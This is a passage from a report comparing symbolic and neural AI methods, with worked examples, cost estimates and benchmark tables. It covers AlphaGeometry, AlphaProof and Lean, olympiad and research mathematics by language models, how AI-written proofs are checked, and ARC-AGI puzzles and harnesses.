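A builder can also use approximations that take little computing during training, and an exact solver only when the system is in use. Marra and colleagues cite work on protein design in which this approach handled several thousand interacting amino acids. They argue from this that the hardness of exact inference does not prove that hybrids cannot scale, which seems right for problems where an approximate training signal is good enough. They present it only as a research hypothesis that explicit logic could reduce what a network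 has to learn and so allow smaller models with less training data.

### Satisfying the rules with the wrong meanings

Even when inference takes little compute, the symbols may not mean what the builder intended. A reasoning shortcut occurs when a system satisfies its rules even though its symbols have the wrong meanings. Marra and colleagues describe a variant of digit addition in which the system is given three images and only the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that classifies every image as 0 satisfies the rule, because 0 + 0 = 0.

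Another of their examples is a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its network may represent pedestrians as red lights, since the car must stop for both, and the car will still drive correctly. If a builder reuses the network in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights, the ambulance may fail to stop for pedestrians. A proof that the system always obeys its rules would not reveal the fault.

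Shortcuts weaken the economic case for hybrids, which rests partly on rules replacing labels, as in the original addition task. The direct remedy is to have people label the intermediate concepts, such as which images show pedestrians, but this brings back some of the labour that the rules saved. Pretrained models can supply the labels instead, but Marra and colleagues warn that the models' mistakes about these concepts may carry over.

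### Whether language models make rules cheap

A language model could write rules far faster than Cyc's staff did. If each rule took 1,000 tokens at an assumed price of 10 dollars per million tokens, each would cost one cent, and 30 million would cost 300,000 dollars. But someone may have to check the rules, and two minutes per rule at Cyc's average labour cost of about 50 dollars an hour would add 50 million dollars. The total would be about a quarter of what Cyc cost, even though writing the rules would be several hundred times cheaper.

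How much checking the rules need depends on their quality, and there is little direct evidence about this. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate into CycL the question of whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result looked nearly right at first glance, but it made the date the thing that touched the object, left out "you", and gave several relations the wrong names or the wrong number of arguments. This is a single sentence translated by a model from 2020, so it is weak evidence about what current models can do.

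The example shows two kinds of error. A program can detect a wrong name or a missing argument automatically, so a language model can regenerate the rule until it is well formed. A well-formed rule with the wrong meaning is harder to catch. Cyc had a tool that flagged new assertions that seemed to contradict old ones, but a false rule that contradicts no existing assertion would pass. Lenat and Marcus proposed using Cyc to repair the model's translations, and using Cyc's existing assertions, paired with English versions, to correct the model. They reported no trial of either proposal.

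Long arguments need very reliable rules. If 1% of the rules were wrong, an argument using 100 rules chosen at random would include no faulty ones only about 37% of the time. To raise that to 90%, at most about one rule in a thousand could be wrong.

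## Geometry and formal proof

Mathematics, like chess, has exact rules, so a symbolic component could find proofs with less compute than a neural network. It could also replace human graders during training or reduce the time mathematicians spend checking finished proofs. A system can achieve any one of these savings without the others.

### How AlphaGeometry works

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems of plane geometry. A symbolic engine first derives every statement it can from the facts of the problem. If these statements don't include the conclusion, a language model proposes an extra point, called an auxiliary construction, and the engine starts again with the larger figure. The loop continues until the engine finds a proof or the program reaches a limit.

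In a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine can't do this at first, because none of its rules lead from the equal sides to the angles. The language model then adds a point D, the midpoint of BC. Now BD = DC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. Since AB = AC as well, the two triangles are congruent, so their angles at B and C are equal. These are also the angles of the original triangle, because D lies on BC.

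One half of the engine applies geometric rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does that one". The other half treats relations between angles, ratios and lengths as linear equations. For example, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d. The program alternates between the halves until neither produces anything new, which typically takes a few seconds to a few minutes on ordinary processors. But the engine cannot add points, and it might need any of infinitely many.

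Few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a program can read, so Trinh's group generated its own proofs. The program drew nearly a billion random sets of premises, and the engine derived what followed from them. The program then traced which premises the proof of each conclusion had used. For instance, a proof that the line HA is perpendicular to BC might use two points, D and E, that don't appear in the conclusion. The program moved such points from the premises into the proof, so that the language model would learn to construct them.

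This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, 9 million of which included auxiliary constructions. Generating them used 100,000 processors for 72 hours, or about 820 years of work for one processor. The language model that learned from them has 151 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth of Chinchilla's size.

### How much the language model added

Trinh and colleagues tested the program on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

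| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Geometric rules only | 7 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine with hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The language model's constructions let the engine solve eleven problems that it could not solve alone. GPT-4's constructions added only one, so training on the engine's own output mattered more than general ability. To give the hand-written heuristics about as much compute as AlphaGeometry, the group ran them on 250 processors for an hour and a half per problem. AlphaGeometry still solved seven more. It solved 21 problems when its search kept only 8 candidate lines of construction at a time instead of 512.

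Better symbolic programs soon narrowed the gap with AlphaGeometry. Wu's method, a classic technique, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations in the coordinates of its points. Trinh's group had reported that it solved ten problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* that a purely symbolic system using the method solved 21. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry raised the total to 27.

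HAGeo, which has no language model, went further. According to *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), it solved 28 of the 30 problems when it chose extra points with heuristics and 25 when it chose them at random. A former IMO gold medallist checked the proofs. HAGeo also solved the geometry problems of the 2024 and 2025 contests in under 20 seconds each.

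Random points were enough to match AlphaGeometry's score, so the learned component seems to have compensated for an engine that was weaker or slower than it needed to be. The 30 problems had been public for nearly two years, so developers could have tuned their programs to them, but they could not have tuned random points.

AlphaGeometry 2, Google DeepMind's next version, kept the loop and improved every part of it. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) describes a language model based on Gemini, a stronger engine, and several search trees that share results. The program solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. Its formal language could express 88% of them, up from 66%.

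The first version had solved about 82% of the problems it could express. If it had solved the newly expressible problems at the same rate, the wider language alone would have raised its overall solve rate to 72%. More than half of the improvement may therefore have come from people extending the symbolic language.

A later system needed much less specialised training. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents InternGeometry, a language-model agent that works with a symbolic engine. It solved 44 of 50 problems, two more than AlphaGeometry 2, after training on 0.004% as many examples (13,000). That count excludes the language model's general training. Most of the problems InternGeometry failed to solve required calculations that the engine could not do.

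### Lean as a training environment

A geometry engine handles only geometry, whereas Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker, can express most of mathematics. Users build proofs with commands called tactics. In a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one tactic introduces "P and Q" as an assumption, a second splits the goal into Q and P, and a third proves each from the assumption. Lean's core then checks the finished proof.

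Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's combination of learning and tree search to Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter network that reads the current goals, proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The search tries the tactics in Lean and discards those that fail. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the proof must cover all of them, so the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest.

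Learning to prove theorems requires many different problems, so a version of Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, producing multiple versions of each. On a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, only 60% of its translations were right. Mistakes did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a formal statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the result either way.

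The translation took about 100,000 days of computing on one of Google's TPU chips, and the reinforcement learning took about 80,000. At an assumed price of 2 dollars per chip-hour, the two together cost 8.6 million dollars. Having people grade one attempt at each of the 80 million problems, at 5 dollars each, would have cost 400 million dollars for the grading alone. The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar point about training on long proofs: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those" (The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*).

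Lean therefore saved much human labour in training, but not compute. More than half of the chip time went into producing problems that Lean could check.

AlphaProof also used a lot of compute on each new problem. Before answering each of the hardest ones, it trained further on hundreds of thousands of Gemini-written variants of that problem, such as simpler or more general versions. The table shows its results on past IMO problems other than geometry, with costs at the same assumed price. The last two rows include this extra training.

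| Compute per problem | Cost per problem | Problems proved | Cost of each additional proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | $0.07 | 33.2% | $0.20 |
| 12 TPU-hours | $24 | 43.7% | $230 |
| 50 TPU-days | $2,400 | 53.9% | $23,000 |
| 500 TPU-days | $24,000 | 58.3% | $490,000 |

A third of the problems took very little computing, but the computing needed for each further proof rose steeply. Exact checking does not remove this problem, because it only identifies which attempts have failed.

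At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each took it two to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together the two programs scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Experts first translated AlphaProof's problems into Lean by hand.

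### Olympiad gold in ordinary language

A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Both systems worked from the original wording of the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI said its model kept to the contestants' time limits and used no tools. One of OpenAI's researchers said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" (The Decoder, 2025, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*).

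OpenAI arranged its own grading, by three former medallists, and didn't disclose the cost per problem. Its model was also well ahead of those available to the public. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions, found that the released models it tried scored below 40% on the same problems.

In July 2026, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 each scored 42 out of 42 in a top maths contest. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. The investor Deedy Das reported perfect scores for four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math. But the contest's organisers graded only Celia and dots-note-3.0. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the other four, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026).

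Cline, which makes software for coding agents, tested eight models on the 2026 problems and published their costs in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 points for $3.23. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights are public, scored 30 points, one above the threshold for gold, for 12 cents. These figures overstate how well the models score for the price, since Cline took the best of several attempts at each problem and counted the price of only one run. Language models graded the answers.

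GPT-5.6 Sol cost 54 cents per problem. AlphaProof cost about 2,400 dollars per problem, about 4,400 times as much, to prove just over half of the older problems. A 5- to 10-fold annual fall in the price of inference would explain a factor of 25 to 100 over two years. Part of the rest may come from the different problems and from the general model's much larger training, which its per-problem cost leaves out. AlphaProof's output was also more valuable, because Lean had verified its proofs.

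Even so, AI systems no longer need a proof checker while solving Olympiad problems, and the best-documented hybrid cost far more to run than later language models. It is unclear whether the language models needed checkers in training, because OpenAI has not described its training in enough detail. The companies behind the two perfect scores of 2026 had not published the details needed to compare model size, compute or number of attempts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026).

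Geometry is the exception where symbolic search still looks much faster. *MechGeo* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the geometry problem of the 2026 IMO in Lean in 82 minutes, with a proof of 569 lines. Two years earlier, another program had to handle geometry for AlphaProof because Lean's library did not cover the subject well enough. HAGeo took 20 seconds for each of the two previous years' problems, which is about 250 times faster than GPT-5.6 Sol, although the problems and hardware were different. This advantage is limited to plane geometry and depends on an engine that people designed for that subject.

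### Agents that write Lean

Research problems lack the known solutions and experienced graders that olympiad problems have. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Proof checkers became more useful again as language models took on such problems, because the models could now write the formal proofs themselves.

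*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) measures this ability on 50 theorems from a leading research journal. People wrote the statements in Lean, and anyone can submit a proof. By 2 October 2026, Axiom Math's system had proved 40 of them, and a system using the open model DeepSeek V4 had proved 33. The published results don't include costs. DeepSeek V4 Flash's 2 cents per Olympiad problem can't be used to estimate an open system's cost per theorem, because those proofs were in ordinary language and many were incomplete.

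Agents have also formalised much larger proofs. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic released in September 2026. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

OpenAI published new results as well as proofs of known ones. In August it announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems on which, it said, there had been no progress for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten solutions came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI put the cost at under 2,000 dollars per result. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't reveal how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

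The release of 6 October 2026 was far larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. If every attempt, successful or not, took three hours and each family answered one problem, the total comes to about 32 hours per family. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so some of the other attempts may also have succeeded.

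A single agent responding to a single prompt produced nearly all of these results, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI had earlier claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars.

About 42% of the main results had Lean versions, and OpenAI planned to add more. Formal proof was therefore not needed to find the results. Here it mainly reduced the work of checking them. If a specialist needed one week per manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 14 working years.

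### What mathematicians still have to check

The early corrections showed that the manuscripts needed checking. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the independent advisory group OpenAI had consulted about the release did not endorse the results.

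*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a separate check of eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem. OSVerify, a tool that uses language models to review proofs written in ordinary language, found a substantial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision.

Reviews by language models can also miss errors. In another case in the same notes, models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked a draft proof in twelve rounds and found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that affected three places. A clean review by a language model is therefore weaker evidence than a Lean proof, in which every step must follow.

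But Lean verifies only the statement it is given. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection. One manuscript concerns a two-dimensional geometric object, but its Lean version doesn't require the object to have two dimensions, an omission OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. The Lean proof may therefore be correct but prove something other than what the manuscript claims.

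The Navier–Stokes proof has led to a similar dispute. A preprint discussed in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) argues that parts of the announced proof don't match their Lean versions. The preprint doesn't judge whether the ordinary-language proof is correct. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 families from the October release and initially marked 19 as having Lean proofs of their main results. In at least two of those, the Lean proof it inspected covered only part of the claim.

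Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, because a reviewer has to read only the theorem and the definitions it depends on. Qiu and colleagues cite a formalization of Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random movement, whose main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results. A program that removes whatever doesn't affect the theorem's meaning left 14 of them for people to check.

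People make mistakes in this remaining part too. Language models audited the Annals collection's 50 formal statements after its team had written and reviewed them, and found errors in 11. The audits also found 7 papers whose published theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Another collection, with 3,604 formal statements, had needed 511 corrections by October 2026.

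AlphaProof could learn from a mistranslated problem, but a mathematician who wants to rely on a theorem needs an exact translation. Language models can help compare ordinary statements with their formal versions, but not yet reliably enough to replace people. Qiu's group collected 197 pairs of ordinary and formal statements from 18 Lean projects. The best of six models correctly judged whether the statements matched in 82.7% of cases, compared with 56% for always answering "no match".

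Newer tools leave some of these decisions to people. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that translates whole papers into Lean and prompts the author to clarify any statement that has more than one reading. *KAPPA* (2026), a system for statistics papers, separates complete proofs from those that rely on outside results, and lists those results for a person to check.

Specialists also have to judge whether a result is new. After OpenAI's August announcement, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean had verified both proofs, but it doesn't compare a proof with the published literature.

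## ARC puzzles: program search against trained models

A chess program starts with the rules of the game and Lean starts with the rules of logic, but a system solving an ARC puzzle has to find the rule itself. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems nobody prepared it for. Researchers have tried both symbolic search and neural networks on them. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, publishes both accuracy and cost per puzzle, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that only 9 of 80 papers on the puzzles reported both cost and performance.

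### A puzzle and its program

In the ARC format described by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) in *ARC Prize 2025*, each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input, with two attempts allowed. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The puzzles require only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

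In the tiny invented example below, 0 stands for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red, and slashes separate the rows.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 200 / 000 / 200 | 001 / 000 / 001 |
| Demonstration 2 | 200 / 200 / 000 | 001 / 001 / 000 |
| Test | 020 / 200 / 002 | ? |

A program of two steps solves it:

output = replace(mirror(input), 2, 1)

The rule flips the grid left to right and turns red into blue, so the answer is 010 / 001 / 100. Turning the grid upside down instead would also fit the first demonstration, but not the second. In real puzzles, several rules often fit every demonstration and give different answers only on the test.

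Two people who tried the private puzzles of the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but more complex rules. At least two ordinary testers solved each of its puzzles. ARC Prize verifies scores on "semi-private" puzzles that it has not published. Scores on the public puzzles are mostly self-reported.

### Blind search and Chollet's alternative

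The simplest way to find a program is to try every possible one. A library of b operations gives b^d programs of d steps, so 100 operations give 10 billion programs of five steps and 10^16 of eight. A computer testing a million programs a second would take under three hours to test all the five-step programs and about 317 years to test the eight-step ones.

The best entries in the first public contest, in 2020, used a form of program search, according to Land (2026) in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*. People designed a library of grid operations, and fast code chained them together until a chain reproduced all the demonstrations. Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that such enumeration could solve up to 50% of ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o, which cost far more to build, had scored 5%.

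Chollet argued that adapting to a new problem requires a stock of reusable functions and the ability to combine them into a new program. In his view, language models had plenty of functions but could not recombine them, so making the models larger hardly helped. He had long favoured program search that uses a neural network to propose promising combinations.

A network could greatly shorten the search. If it narrowed the choice to 5 operations at each step, only 390,625 eight-step programs would remain, and searching them at the same speed would take less than half a second. The network would have to run about 98,000 times, once for each partial program, which would take about 98 seconds at a millisecond per run. But it has to keep the right operation at every step. If it has a 90% chance of doing so at each step, the chance that it succeeds at all eight is only 43%.

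### Language models that write programs

By 2024, researchers were using language models to propose programs. The models wrote whole programs in Python, so nobody had to design a library of grid operations. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports what these systems cost. Ryan Greenblatt's system sampled thousands of programs for each puzzle, at an estimated cost of $400. Jeremy Berman's system improved its programs over successive generations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs, the system ran them on the demonstrations, and the model revised those that came closest to the correct outputs. The system reached 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $29 per puzzle.

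Running a candidate program on the demonstrations takes almost no compute and rules out most wrong candidates, much as Lean rejects faulty proofs. But this check is weaker than Lean's, because a program can pass every demonstration and still contain the wrong rule.

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, OpenAI's second reasoning model. It scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize now prices these runs at $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, but it has changed the figures twice because OpenAI had not set a price for the model. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted an early figure of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. *ARC-AGI-2*, which introduced the second set, gave $200 for the smaller run and $20,000 for the larger. The token counts, 335,000 and 57 million per puzzle, are more dependable. ARC Prize had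 paid people about $5 per puzzle.

Chollet took the result as support for his view. He suggested, while calling it speculation, that o3 was searching through programs written in ordinary language, with its chain of reasoning as the program. He saw two weaknesses in this approach. A computer can't run such programs, so another model has to judge whether they are right, and the system depends on examples of reasoning that people have labelled. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles.

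Two systems from 2025 allow a rough comparison of code with ordinary language. Berman switched from Python to evolving written instructions, using Grok 4, and reached 79.6% at $8.42. Pang stayed with Python and had the system build a library of reusable functions as it went, which gave nearly the same score, 77.1%, for less than a third of the cost, $2.56. The systems differed in other ways too, so this is only modest evidence for Chollet's point.

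### Small networks trained on the puzzles

Other researchers reduced the computing needed by using small neural networks. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth as many as Chinchilla. It starts with a guess at the output grid and revises it up to 16 times, updating an internal working state before each revision. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the paper that introduced it.

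CompressARC, a neural network with only 76,000 parameters, trains just on the puzzle it is solving. For each puzzle, it starts with random weights and adjusts them to describe the grids as briefly as possible, because the shortest description probably captures the rule. Gradient descent, the ordinary method of training networks, takes the place of a search through programs. CompressARC solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes each on a desktop graphics card. At an assumed rental price of 15 cents an hour, that is 5 cents per puzzle.

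NVARC won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, scoring 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. It trains a network further on each puzzle's demonstrations before answering. A few months earlier, the best plain model in a comparison by ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4, had scored 8.6% at $1.93 per puzzle. For a time, specialised networks were better and cheaper than frontier models.

The cheapest result so far comes from *BDH-CQ* (2026), which reports 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with a network of 150 million parameters, at $0.0007 per puzzle. GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low reasoning setting, scored 34.2% at 57 times the cost. The small network's score is self-reported and comes from the public puzzles. The $0.0007 covers only chip rental, whereas Luna's price includes OpenAI's margin.

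None of these networks searches through symbolic programs when it solves a puzzle, but symbolic programs helped train some of them. BDH-CQ's training data included RE-ARC and ARC-GEN, two collections in which hand-written code generates any number of variations on ARC puzzles. Part of the symbolic work had moved into preparing the training data, as it did when DeepMind trained a chess network on Stockfish's assessments.

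### Systems built around commercial models

Chollet and colleagues use the term "refinement loop" for systems like Berman's, which generate solutions, check them and improve the best ones. In late 2025, ARC Prize added a leaderboard category for such loops built around commercial models. The company Poetiq used one to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. ARC Prize verified this result. Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle.

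Johan Land, an independent researcher, generated up to 29 solutions per puzzle with models from three companies. In a full set, eight came from reasoning about the grids as text, ten from pictures of the grids and eleven from writing programs. If the early solutions agreed, the system stopped there. Otherwise, three copies of GPT-5.2 read all the solutions and chose among them. ARC Prize verified scores of 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $38.99 per puzzle, and 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.40.

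Land's own run on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles shows how much the programs contributed. The system generated all 29 solutions for 130 test grids, and at least one was right for 108 of those grids. Only programs were right in 7 cases, only pictures in 6 and only text in 2. Without the programs, the system would have had no correct solution for about 6% of the 108 grids. Pictures added nearly as many, so a large part of the benefit came from looking at each puzzle in different ways.

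In each row of the table, a developer spent more per puzzle on the same model or, in Land's case, on a group of models that included it. The last column shows the points gained per tenfold increase in cost.

| Change | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle | Points per tenfold cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview: 6 to 1,024 samples | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% to 87.5% | $26 to $4,560 | 5 |
| Grok 4 to Berman's 2025 system | ARC-AGI-1 | 68% to 79.6% | $1 to $8.42 | 13 |
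| Gemini 3 Pro to Poetiq's system | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% to 54% | $0.81 to $31 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 to Land's system | ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% to 72.9% | $1.90 to $38.99 | 15 |

Organised search gained more points per dollar than sampling o3 more often, although o3 started from a higher score than most. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning setting from "high" to "extra high" was much better value than organised search, adding 9.6 points on ARC-AGI-2 while raising the cost from $1.39 to $1.90. Land's system was therefore worth using only once the reasoning setting could go no higher. Its official cost may be inflated, because many calls to OpenAI's servers failed and had to be repeated; on the public puzzles it cost $19.69.

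### Where the fall in cost came from

The next table compares the price of similar scores on ARC-AGI-1 at different times. All the later prices are for plain models. The Gemini 3 Pro figure comes from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), and the GPT-5 Mini figure from The Decoder.

| Score | Earlier price | Later price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 54% | $29 (Berman, 2024) | $0.12 (GPT-5 Mini, August 2025) | 240-fold |
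| About 75% | $26 (o3-preview, December 2024) | $0.49 (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) | 53-fold |
| 85 to 88% | $4,560 (o3-preview, December 2024) | $0.17 (Gemini 3 Flash, by early 2026) | 27,000-fold |
| 94.5 to 98% | $11.40 (Land, submitted December 2025) | $0.52 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, first half of 2026) | 22-fold |

The 27,000-fold fall exaggerates the progress, because taking 1,024 samples was a very expensive way to gain 12 points. The 53-fold fall in eleven months is a fairer measure, and is still several times faster than the general fall in inference prices, which is 5- to 10-fold a year.

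No system had reached 98% before Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Land's 94.5% is the closest earlier comparison. The price per puzzle has probably fallen further since. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 98.5% in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't list costs. Google charges 25 to 30% as much per token for Flash as for Gemini 3.1 Pro, based on prices listed by AnotherWrapper (2026). If Flash used as many tokens as Pro, a puzzle would cost 13 to 16 cents.

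Explicit program search seems to account for little of this. The best case for it is Pang's system, which slightly exceeded the score of o3-preview's smaller run at a tenth of the price. But that system also used newer language models, and Gemini 3 Pro soon reached about the same score without an external search, for a fifth of Pang's price. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 came within about a point of Poetiq's score for a sixteenth of the cost. Adding search around a model mostly produced higher scores a few months early, at a high price, and the next models then reached those scores for much less money.

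This comparison could miss symbolic work inside the companies. Developers may have trained their models on puzzles generated by programs, or used code to check the answers, and neither would show in the price per puzzle. If Chollet is right about how reasoning models work, the models have also learned to do a kind of program search. That would support his account of intelligence, but the search would run on a neural network and so would still have a neural network's computing costs.

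Familiarity with the test may explain another part of the fall. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those numbers, although it had received only the numbers. Chollet and colleagues concluded that its training data included a lot of ARC material. They could not tell how much this raised the scores, or whether the companies had included the material on purpose.

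### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player must work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. The score depends on completing the levels and on using few actions. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* reports a record of 1.5%, set with over $10,000 of computing on 55 games. Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2% in July.

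A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Decoder reported that this harness discards the model's reasoning after each action. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly tripled when its reasoning was kept and older parts of the conversation were condensed. Sol's official score was 7.8%.

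ARC Prize then added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which allows both features. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives Astra's results and the cost of the full test in each harness.

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
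| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no extra reasoning than in the standard harness with the maximum. On the games it solved in both, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster with the adapter. The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

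More reasoning often lowered the cost of the whole test, probably because working out a game sooner reduces the number of turns needed. Even so, Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, assuming the test still had 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

The adapter saves a lot of compute by keeping the earlier reasoning, so the network doesn't have to repeat it. This saving isn't a symbolic contribution, because the adapter doesn't apply rules of its own, search through moves or check answers.

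Astra's notes come closer to symbolic methods. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a planned move. This notation is an explicit representation, but the network still had to interpret it, so the notation alone does not replace neural computation with a procedure that needs less computing.

In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code, and it built hybrids. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols, then checked the predictions against what happened. People supplied only the means to run code. ARC Prize gives no score or cost for this run, so it is unclear how much computing the programs saved. The approach can also work with small models. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first prize for open-source ARC-AGI-3 systems to Tufa Labs, whose small language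 model plays by writing and running Python.

By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1%. ARC Prize's list does not identify the harness used for these scores, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the adapter score. Cheaper models that do well on the older puzzles score far lower on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% and 5.8%. The steep fall in the price of solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles is therefore a poor guide to the price of solving unfamiliar kinds of problems.

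## Planning for puzzles and robots

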